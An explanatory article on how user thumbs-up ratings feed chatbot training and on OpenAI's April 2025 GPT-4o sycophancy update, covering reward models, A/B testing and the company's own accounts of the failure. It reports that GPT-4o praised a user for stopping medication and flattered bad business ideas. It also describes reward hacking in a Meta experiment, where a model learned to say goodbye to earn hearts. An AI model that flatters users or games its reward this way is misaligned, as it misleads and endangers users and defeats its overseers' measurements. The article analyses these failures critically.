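# User Thumbs-Up Ratings and the GPT-4o Sycophancy Episode of April 2025

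## How do thumbs-up ratings become part of a chatbot's training?

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its answers that let users rate them. OpenAI uses these ratings to compare versions of the chatbot. It has also used them in training, so past users' approval helps shape the answers later users get. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flattered and agreed with users so excessively that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company listed a new training signal based on thumbs ratings among the likely contributors.

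How much blame the ratings deserve for the sycophancy depends on how clicks enter training, and so does whether the ratings were still a fair measure of what served people. Some of the users who clicked had been talking to ChatGPT for a long time and may have picked up their tastes from it.

### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. The base model can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers then shape how it answers through further training, called post-training.

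*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published the week after the failed update, describes the company's post-training procedure. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts without being shown a correct answer. A scoring system rates the responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After enough repetitions, the model produces whatever the score rewards, whether or not that is what the designers intended.

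Developers call such a score a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several. It said these assess whether answers are correct and helpful, whether they fit the Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), whether they are safe, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, and the model's final behaviour depends on the weights as much as on the signals. OpenAI has not published the weights or the make-up of its "primary reward signal", which by its account had been holding flattery in check.

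In the early systems, the human judgement behind the reward came from paid raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote ideal answers for a fine-tuning set of some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst for a set of some 33,000. OpenAI then trained a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answer the contractors would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored answers to about 31,000 prompts without human involvement.

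A reward model of this type usually relies on a simple formula for comparisons. It gives every answer a number $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the chance is 50%; if A leads by 2 points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices.

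### One click on one answer

The formula needs two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs rating is a binary label on only one. ChatGPT does sometimes show a user two answers and ask them to choose. The person and the prompt are the same for both, so a preference has to come from some difference between the answers. With a thumbs-up, the user may have clicked because the answer was good, because the question was easy, or because they were in a cheerful mood. A missing rating is even harder to interpret, since most people never click anything.

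A thumbs-up rates one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. Developers handle this in two main ways, and the more familiar is to train a reward model to predict the click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives the fullest public account of this method. It uses the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message, which, like a thumbs-up, record approval of a single answer.

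Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Meta assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 if the answer received a heart or a 0 if it didn't. A 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the user disliked the answer. The team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. The resulting reward model estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train three versions, with rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

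Adding a new signal can dilute the old ones. At the aggressive setting, the weight on safety was unchanged, but its share of the total fell from 30% to about 23% because the total had grown. Han and colleagues found that the model's helpfulness score fell by 4% at the moderate setting and by 16% at the aggressive one, and that safety declined at both.

They also ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version, others get the old one, and the developer compares their ratings and usage. The moderate version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. The aggressive version was more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began saying goodbye when users didn't want to end the conversation, because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message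 to earn one. The word appeared in 2.8% of the aggressive version's responses, against 0.72% at baseline. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score through a surface feature that happens to accompany approval. The heart-predicting model also appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

The other way is to drop the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed the best-known method for this. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The method keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and, for each rated answer, computes

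$$r = \log \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the model in training}}{\text{probability of the answer under the frozen copy}}$$

This is zero at the start and rises as training makes the answer more likely. A reference point $z_0$ tracks how far the model as a whole has moved from the copy. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to shrink, is then

$$1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \text{ after a thumbs-up}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \text{ after a thumbs-down}$$

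with $\beta$ setting how soon the curve flattens. Take $\beta = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$ to keep the arithmetic easy. An answer with a thumbs-up starts at a loss of 1/2, and once the model has become twice as likely to give it, the loss is 1/3. An answer with a thumbs-down gets to 1/3 when the model has become half as likely to give it. No second answer enters the sum at any point.

By default, the method from Ethayarajh and colleagues gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels equal weight. In their experiments, it generally worked best when the good examples, taken together, counted for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. Some accounts overstate the role of loss aversion in the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces it with the idea that a thumbs-down should push the model harder than a thumbs-up, because people feel losses more sharply than gains. The method allows that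 weighting but does not require it.

OpenAI has not made public which method it used. It called its thumbs data "an additional reward signal", which fits a model that predicts clicks, like Meta's, better than direct training on labels, but that wording is weak evidence.

### Why developers want the clicks

The most obvious reason to train on thumbs-up ratings is cost, since users rate answers for free and contractors have to be paid and instructed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that free feedback could let a company train continuously, and that companies also have a commercial interest in satisfied users who keep coming back.

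ChatGPT has so many users that even rare clicks could produce a lot of training data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the April episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a thousand of them clicked a thumb once a week, OpenAI would collect half a million labels every week, about fifteen times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's whole reward-model dataset. That click rate is hypothetical, since OpenAI has not said how often people click.

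Developers also hope that clicks carry information that contractors cannot supply. Paid raters follow written guidelines, which Han and colleagues argued reflect what researchers think users want. To check that the clicks were meaningful, they compared them with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This is a correlation, and users who stay don't necessarily benefit. The people who react also don't represent all users. Meta's heart reactions, for example, were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

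OpenAI warns on its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may add the entire conversation to its training data, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a thumbs rating.

### What sycophancy means

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan for a café that would lose money on every cup. A sycophantic reply would praise her vision and tell her to sign the lease, instead of telling her that her price is too low.

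A warm reply isn't sycophantic as long as it mentions the price. In early 2025, The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act like a "firm sounding board" instead of a "sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still lists avoiding sycophancy among the default behaviours the company trains towards. Anthropic has defined sycophancy in terms a classifier can check. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company described looking for whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit, and speaks frankly.

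Users often give a thumbs rating before they can know whether a reply helped them. The woman with the café clicks within a minute of reading the reply, long before her first month's accounts could show whether the advice was good. Williams and colleagues, who trained models on simulated user feedback, listed this short-sightedness among the reasons real feedback may reward the wrong thing. Two others were that users like validation and cannot always see what a chatbot got wrong.

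### Biased ratings and drifting ratings

Ratings can mislead in two ways that look similar to a developer. One is bias, where ratings consistently depart from what serves users, whichever chatbot they are rating. Suppose a cook adjusts her recipes to her diners' comment cards, and the diners have always liked more salt than is good for them. They will ask for salt from opening night, and they would have asked any other cook for it too.

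A signal drifts when its relation to what serves people changes over time. Suppose the diners in another town arrive with moderate tastes, but the cook salts her soup heavily. After a year of her cooking, ordinary soup tastes of nothing to them, and they too ask for salt on their cards, though they would have sent the same soup back on opening night. The two faults can also occur together, in diners who liked salt to begin with and now like it more.

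If users' ratings of a chatbot are merely biased, the probability that a user gives a thumbs-up to a particular flattering answer is too high, but it stays the same no matter which model the user has been using. If the model causes the ratings to drift, the probability for that same answer changes as users spend time with the model.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term using the example of a recommender system, which can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so they are easier to predict.

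Some drift falls outside this definition. If people came to enjoy flattery because of social media or another company's chatbot, ChatGPT's ratings would drift, but ChatGPT would not have caused it. Krueger and colleagues also stress that the shifts a system induces are not bad in themselves. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes, as intended. They distinguish a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user likes. In the restaurant example, diners who hate salt may stop coming. Requests for more salt would then appear on a larger share of the cards, although no diner's taste had changed.

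Ethayarajh and colleagues, who developed one of these training methods, wrote in their impact statement that models affect the preferences of the people who use them, and that deploying models trained this way at scale risks making those preferences more alike.

Bias and drift are hard to tell apart in practice because training repeats. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a developer can collect new comparisons on the newest model, train a new reward model on them, and repeat the process. Thumbs ratings always concern whichever model people are using at the time. Suppose the ratings favour flattery by a fixed amount, and each round of training moves the model part of the way towards what they reward. The model then becomes more flattering with each round, even though users' tastes have not changed. Steadily increasing sycophancy therefore does not prove that a chatbot has changed its users.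 That would require evidence that people had begun to rate the same answers differently.

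## What happened in April 2025, and why did testing not stop it?

The name GPT-4o covered a series of models. After OpenAI put the first one into ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, each with fresh post-training. OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one new model and evaluate that model before launch.

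OpenAI began rolling out the faulty update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The company expected users to notice little. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April described better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better judgment about when to save a memory about the user, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave the fullest outside account of the launch in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that staff called the new model HH and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on X as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality".

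### Complaints, a patch and a rollback

Many users complained on X and Reddit over the weekend, often with screenshots. In an exchange that VentureBeat (2025) reproduced, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, who they said were responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in misspelled and ungrammatical English, and the chatbot estimated it at 130 to 145, which would be higher than at least about 98% of people. When another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

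Many of these users were trying to provoke the model. The message about radio signals was an example prompt from an account that often criticises AI. The screenshots are therefore good evidence of what the updated model could say to someone in a crisis, but not of how often it did so. OpenAI's own description was no milder, though, and said that the model had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

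By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had given GPT-4o an annoying and overly sycophantic personality, though parts of them were very good, and that fixes were on the way. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. New instructions take effect quickly but don't change the trained model. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found "an antidote". The new prompt was not enough, and OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. It later blamed the problem mostly on training.

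The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped the models. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that on Tuesday 29 April Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, with details of training and testing, on Friday 2 May.

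### Which version came back?

OpenAI did not identify the model it had gone back to in either post, beyond calling it an earlier or previous version of GPT-4o. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. If that were right, OpenAI would have discarded five months of work to remove the flattery.

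That doesn't fit the company's release notes, which list two other updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between November and the end of April, on 29 January and 27 March 2025. The version before HH was therefore the one from March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that OpenAI went back to the late-March model, which staff called GG. The November date may have come from the way OpenAI names models in its API, the interface for outside developers. Some model names there include a fixed date, but OpenAI offered the March version only as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said a dated release would follow in the coming weeks. Anyone who looked up the last dated GPT-4o would have found the November version.

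OpenAI restored the March model, which users had already complained about. CTV News quoted a user who said in late March that ChatGPT's tone had changed from neutral and cold to that of "a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* linked the 27 March update to sycophancy and mentioned Reddit threads, with thousands of upvotes, about a chatbot that would not push back on even the worst ideas. The article was online by 23 April, before anyone outside the company's tests had used HH. Altman also referred to "the last couple of" updates, which covers more than the one he was withdrawing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted GG among the sycophantic versions he meant, and reported that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

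The problem may have started even before March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that Altman and other company leaders received an influx of emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not release GG until 27 March, so some of these people had probably been talking to an older model. These reports from users and journalists do not measure how much more flattering HH was than GG, but they make it unlikely that the rollback returned ChatGPT to a version free of the problem.

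### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's tests before launch included offline evaluations, which use fixed questions and no live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well on them, including the ones about behaviour. OpenAI later conceded that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Fixed questions can reveal flattery only if someone designs them to. For example, a tester might ask the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and check whether the answer changes.

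OpenAI said that when it released HH, its launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance or on mirroring, where a model imitates the user. This gap was odd because the Model Spec already instructed the model not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The company would not have had to invent a test from scratch. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed two public sets of test questions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had started work on its own tests but had not finished them.

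The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also examined answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. It tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. For the most capable new models, it also checks for catastrophic risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and hires outsiders to attack the model. A flattering model can pass all of these checks. The user in the exchange about radio signals had no ill intent and asked for nothing dangerous, and the harm came from ChatGPT's praise.

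Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to the new model to judge whether its responses feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some of the designers said that HH "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI and its employees differ over how clear that warning was. In its post of 2 May, the company wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told them that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

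The two accounts may be compatible. "Flagged" could mean that nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, which is roughly the DeepLearning.AI article's interpretation. Testers could still have found it without being told to look. If OpenAI meant that no tester had raised sycophancy by name before launch, its account is hard to reconcile with the existence of the channel. The employees spoke to the newspaper from memory, some of them anonymously, and OpenAI was defending its reputation. The messages in the channel would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

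### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the launch followed a long selection process. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said one version, HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

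That second measure, the rate at which users returned each day or week, had become important to the company by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which some researchers thought was irrelevant. OpenAI had a favourable A/B result and good offline scores, but a team of specialists disliked the model. It chose to launch. In its own account, the company said it had considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it described the launch as "the wrong call".

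In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2025) explained why the choice would have seemed reasonable to the people making it. He estimated that a launch involves something like hundreds of signals and that nearly all of them looked good for HH. Researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, and new models often feel slightly strange in ways that turn out not to matter. A team that held back every update that struck someone as odd would release very little.

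This explains why Model Behavior's doubts, which had no score behind them, lost to measured results. Adler later asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The answer isn't obvious, since a model can flatter in ways that a given set of questions misses, but even an imperfect score would have put the testers' complaint among the metrics. Georgetown Law's brief, published three months later, still listed as open questions who had authorised the release and what score a model needed to pass.

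### Why the A/B test was not a second opinion

OpenAI trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then compared it with the old model in an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of clicks. The test was therefore not fully independent of training, even though real people were reacting to the finished model. If users are more likely to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the training makes the model more flattering, and users in the test then rate it higher for that.

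Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up rises with an answer's usefulness plus half its flattery. If training on thumbs-ups makes answers one point less useful and four points more flattering, that sum rises by one point. An A/B test scored on thumbs-ups would then record an improvement even though the answers had become worse. Running the test on more users would make the result more certain but no more informative about usefulness.

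The Meta experiment with heart reactions followed this pattern. The version trained most heavily on hearts did worst on helpfulness but received the most hearts in the A/B test, so a developer who had only the heart count would have released it.

A/B tests on clicks can still catch some faults. If a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model that predicts clicks, the chatbot may learn to exploit errors in the predictions and write answers that score well but that no real user likes. Live users wouldn't give those answers a thumbs-up, so the test would expose the problem. But the test can't expose a gap between what users click on and what is good for them, because it measures only clicks.

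Besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI looked at side-by-side comparisons and at how much people used each version. When several measures agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of how people use one button. But a user who enjoys praise may give it a thumbs-up, prefer it in a comparison and come back for more the next day, so the measures can agree and still all be wrong in the same way. They are also averages, so if one conversation in ten thousand involved a person about to stop their medication, ChatGPT could encourage all of those people to stop and the average rating would hardly change.

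Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, suggested why the public disliked a model that test users had liked. She compared it to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it did well in taste tests, then had to withdraw as its main product. Flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison, she wrote in a post that Nolan quoted, but users hate flattery when it is everywhere. This explains good results in side-by-side comparisons better than it explains people returning daily, because returning daily involves repeated use.

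The complaints may also have come from a different group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and people who post screenshots of chatbots on X are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. Seeing the praise in public may also have changed how people judged it. A user who reads in private that his questions are brilliant may well believe it until he sees that hundreds of strangers have received the same compliment. OpenAI has not published the size, length or results of the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed. If the complaints did come from a different group, a majority of users may have been content with HH throughout, and OpenAI withdrew it because a minority could see what was wrong.

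### Do A/B tests select for chatbots that keep people talking?

Some critics think A/B tests cause sycophancy as well as failing to detect it. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, wrote on X that the company's behaviour was "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", VentureBeat reported. He said the same thing was happening with Microsoft's Copilot.

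In this argument, chatbot development works like selective breeding. A company tests variants of its chatbot on users, keeps the one with the best figures and builds the next set from it. If the figures include how often people return, each round favours variants that bring people back, whatever the reason. Some will do so by being more useful. Others will do so by agreeing with the user, ending each answer with a question that invites another message, or never saying that they don't know something. This second kind should turn up often, because making a model more agreeable is easier than making it more useful. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a manipulative chatbot.

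Lambert gives a partial reply in his essay. He had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and he wrote that raising user retention "isn't remotely on their radar" because they have more pressing problems, such as which sensitive topics a model should discuss. He also rejected the theory, popular among his acquaintances, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose and retreated only when people objected. This is a good reply to an accusation about motives but a weaker one to the argument from selection, since the people who train a model may not be the people who decide which model to release. OpenAI's product side was watching return rates in April 2025.

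A stronger objection is that A/B tests provide too little information to have done much to form a chatbot's personality, though they can nudge it towards keeping its users. A yes-or-no launch decision carries at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of five candidates carries at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the model after scoring a great many separate answers.

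The size of the nudge depends on how much the candidates differ. If five candidates vary at random in how well they retain users, the best will on average be a little more than one standard deviation above the mean. That gain is negligible when the five are nearly identical, but large when some have been trained hard in the direction the test rewards. Gains also add up over successive rounds if each starts from the last winner, although a company that runs hundreds of tests a year will use most of them for matters unrelated to personality.

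Selection by A/B test alone is therefore a weak explanation for the April change, which happened in a single update. It is more plausible as the last step. The training recipe for HH included user clicks, which could have produced a candidate noticeably more flattering than the model it was to replace. The A/B test would then have been needed only for the decision to release it. Model Behavior complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, and users were found to be more likely to return to it daily. Both observations may reflect the same trait. Checking this would require knowing how flattering the other finalists were and whether the less flattering ones did worse with users, and OpenAI has released neither comparison.

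## What caused the change, as far as is known?

Whatever role the A/B test played, something in training must have made HH more flattering than the March model it replaced. OpenAI gave two explanations within four days. They overlap but do not fully match, and OpenAI heavily hedged the more detailed one.

### Two explanations in one week

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said the model's answers had become supportive but insincere as a result. OpenAI stated this explanation without hedging but included little that anyone could check. It did not say which feedback it meant, or whether the mistake lay in training the model or in deciding to launch it. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

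OpenAI gave a more detailed and more cautious explanation in its post of 2 May. It said the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. It gave the new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an example. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, was "likely amplifying" the shift.

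Taken literally, "amplifying" means that the other changes would have produced some shift towards flattery anyway and that the ratings made it larger. The post supports the claim that thumbs-up clicks probably contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy, but not the common summary that they caused it.

The two posts also differ on what was new. On 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of teaching its models to follow the Model Spec. Three days later, it said the update had introduced an "additional" signal based on that feedback. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in training in another way, for instance to help engineers choose conversations for fine-tuning. The change in April would then have been to give the feedback its own score in reinforcement learning. Someone who read only the later post could easily conclude that OpenAI had never trained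 on thumbs feedback before.

The 29 April post said the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, so that it would feel "more intuitive and effective". If engineers had trained directly for a warmer or more engaging manner, that would be an obvious possible cause. But the list in the 2 May post doesn't include a personality change, unless it is among the "others" that OpenAI didn't name.

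Some people at OpenAI were less guarded. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that on Monday 28 April the teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco, reviewed the components of HH and concluded that "the culprit" was giving too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked. The journalists date this finding to the same few days as the hedged public post, so its greater certainty doesn't seem to come from a longer investigation. It may reflect what engineers privately believed, or the newspaper's need to be brief. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback.

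Later summaries claimed more than OpenAI had. In the same brief, Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had given more weight to user satisfaction and that the system had learned to please the customer immediately instead of helping. OpenAI had said that it added a new signal and that the main one lost influence. OpenAI may have chosen heavier weights, but the main signal could have lost influence without that, because adding a signal is enough to dilute the others, as in Meta's experiment with hearts.

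### How changes that are safe alone can fail together

Several good changes can combine into a bad one, as the simple arithmetic below shows. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has released none.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the candid answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.40. A second reward, which predicts users' ratings, scores them 0.45 and 0.85. Training combines the two, with weight $w$ on users' ratings and $1 - w$ on the main reward:

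$$\text{candid} = 0.70(1-w) + 0.45w = 0.70 - 0.25w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.40(1-w) + 0.85w = 0.40 + 0.45w$$

The flattering answer scores higher only if $0.70w > 0.30$, or $w$ is above about 0.43. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.625 to 0.535, so reinforcement learning still discourages flattery.

Suppose that the other changes in the update make the main reward worse at recognising flattery, so that it scores the flattering answer 0.60 instead of 0.40. With no weight on users' ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. But the threshold for $w$ has fallen to 0.20, so a weight of 0.3 now gives the flattering answer the higher total.

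| | No weight on users' ratings | Weight of 0.3 on users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward gives flattery 0.40 | Candid 0.70, flattering 0.40 | Candid 0.625, flattering 0.535 |
| Main reward gives flattery 0.60 | Candid 0.70, flattering 0.60 | Candid 0.625, flattering 0.675 |

The threshold follows a general rule. If the main reward prefers candour by a margin $m$ and users prefer flattery by a margin $u$, flattery wins when

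$$w > \frac{m}{m+u}$$

A developer who watches only $w$ can therefore be surprised by a change in $m$. OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data could have reduced that margin, but both effects are plausible. A reward model trained on older conversations may score new kinds of prompts unreliably. An answer that mentions something the user said last month may get credit for being attentive, even if it only flatters the user.

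The example also shows why it is hard to blame a single change. If engineers add each change to the old model separately, both pass. If they start with the full package and remove either change, the problem goes away. OpenAI tested changes separately, so every change could pass even if the combination failed. The engineers who blamed the weight on users' ratings could also have been right, because lowering $w$ from 0.3 to 0.15 in the example would have restored the candid answer. The explanations "each may have played a part" and "we weighted the ratings too heavily" can both be true.

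Even a lead of 0.05 can matter, because reinforcement learning repeats its adjustment many times. If flattery scores slightly higher each time, a model that flatters in one answer out of ten can end up flattering in most of them. The change in behaviour can therefore be far larger than the change in weights that caused it.

Real training involves many prompts, and the main reward favours candour more strongly on some than on others. Flattery would win first where that preference is weakest. On a mathematics problem, users and the main reward both mostly favour the right answer, but a question about a marriage or a screenplay has no agreed answer to check against. Lambert wondered whether HH might have been a far better assistant in most interactions and a failure only in personal reflection and debate. That would fit its good scores on the offline evaluations, although OpenAI has not broken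 down its results in a way that would confirm it.

### Did the model exploit its reward?

Lambert proposed a slightly different mechanism. He thought OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this reward model "proved too easy to over-optimize against". Over-optimization happens when training raises a score so far that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. He also wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, but the tendency is plausible because praise is easier to add than accuracy.

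HH seems to have learned behavior that many people approved of, at least during the A/B test. Answers that scored well only on the reward model would have done badly with real users, so HH's success in the test suggests that the reward model's main fault was not poor prediction of clicks.

In the invented example, the flattering answer scores higher even if the user scores predict clicks perfectly. Improving the reward model's accuracy would not have fixed this and might have made it worse.

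### What the company has not released

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, data on how users rated HH's answers, or any ablations. An ablation retrains a model with one ingredient left out to measure how much that ingredient contributed. The three named changes allow eight possible versions of the model, from one with none of them to HH, which has all three. The three versions with a single change are close to what OpenAI had already looked at. The three with one change missing would best show which changes were responsible, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained them. Each version would also need to be tested for sycophancy.

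Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also general and unverified. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses, but did not report how often users had rewarded flattery in the data behind HH.

Rolling back to the March model removed the worst of the behaviour, which is good evidence that the fault was in the new model. But the rollback took out the thumbs signal, the memory work and the fresher data all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

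There are still reasons to take the company's account seriously. OpenAI had access to the training recipe and a strong incentive to find the fault quickly, and the public post, Jang's remark and the employees' recollections all point to user feedback. Meta's experiment shows that the mechanism can work. But this explanation was not the most embarrassing one available, because it let OpenAI admit an engineering mistake while sharing the blame with users for liking flattery too much.

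### A new fault or more of an old one?

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o long before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the version printed in the Indian newspaper Mint, reported that the company had shifted towards relying on users' one-click feedback instead of professional evaluations, and that this shift had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A memo in which Altman asked for better use of the same kind of data prompted the article. Low (2025) reproduced a longer text of the article on his blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, with details from people who had worked on the model.

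According to the Journal, GPT-4o performed so well with the public largely because OpenAI had trained it on side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model described training a language model to have the same preferences as users, then putting it into the algorithm and maximising the score. OpenAI had used the same kind of reward model for InstructGPT, but with contractors choosing between responses instead of users.

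The Journal's sources said OpenAI was already using the method before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. The company then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. It did far better than expected. OpenAI also runs similar comparisons and calls the result the "win rate".

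This gap shows that user signals improved something the internal tests missed. The model may have learned to flatter people without becoming more capable, or it may have improved in ways that people sensibly value but tests of science and reasoning don't measure, such as clearer explanations, a better tone in letters and answers of the right length.

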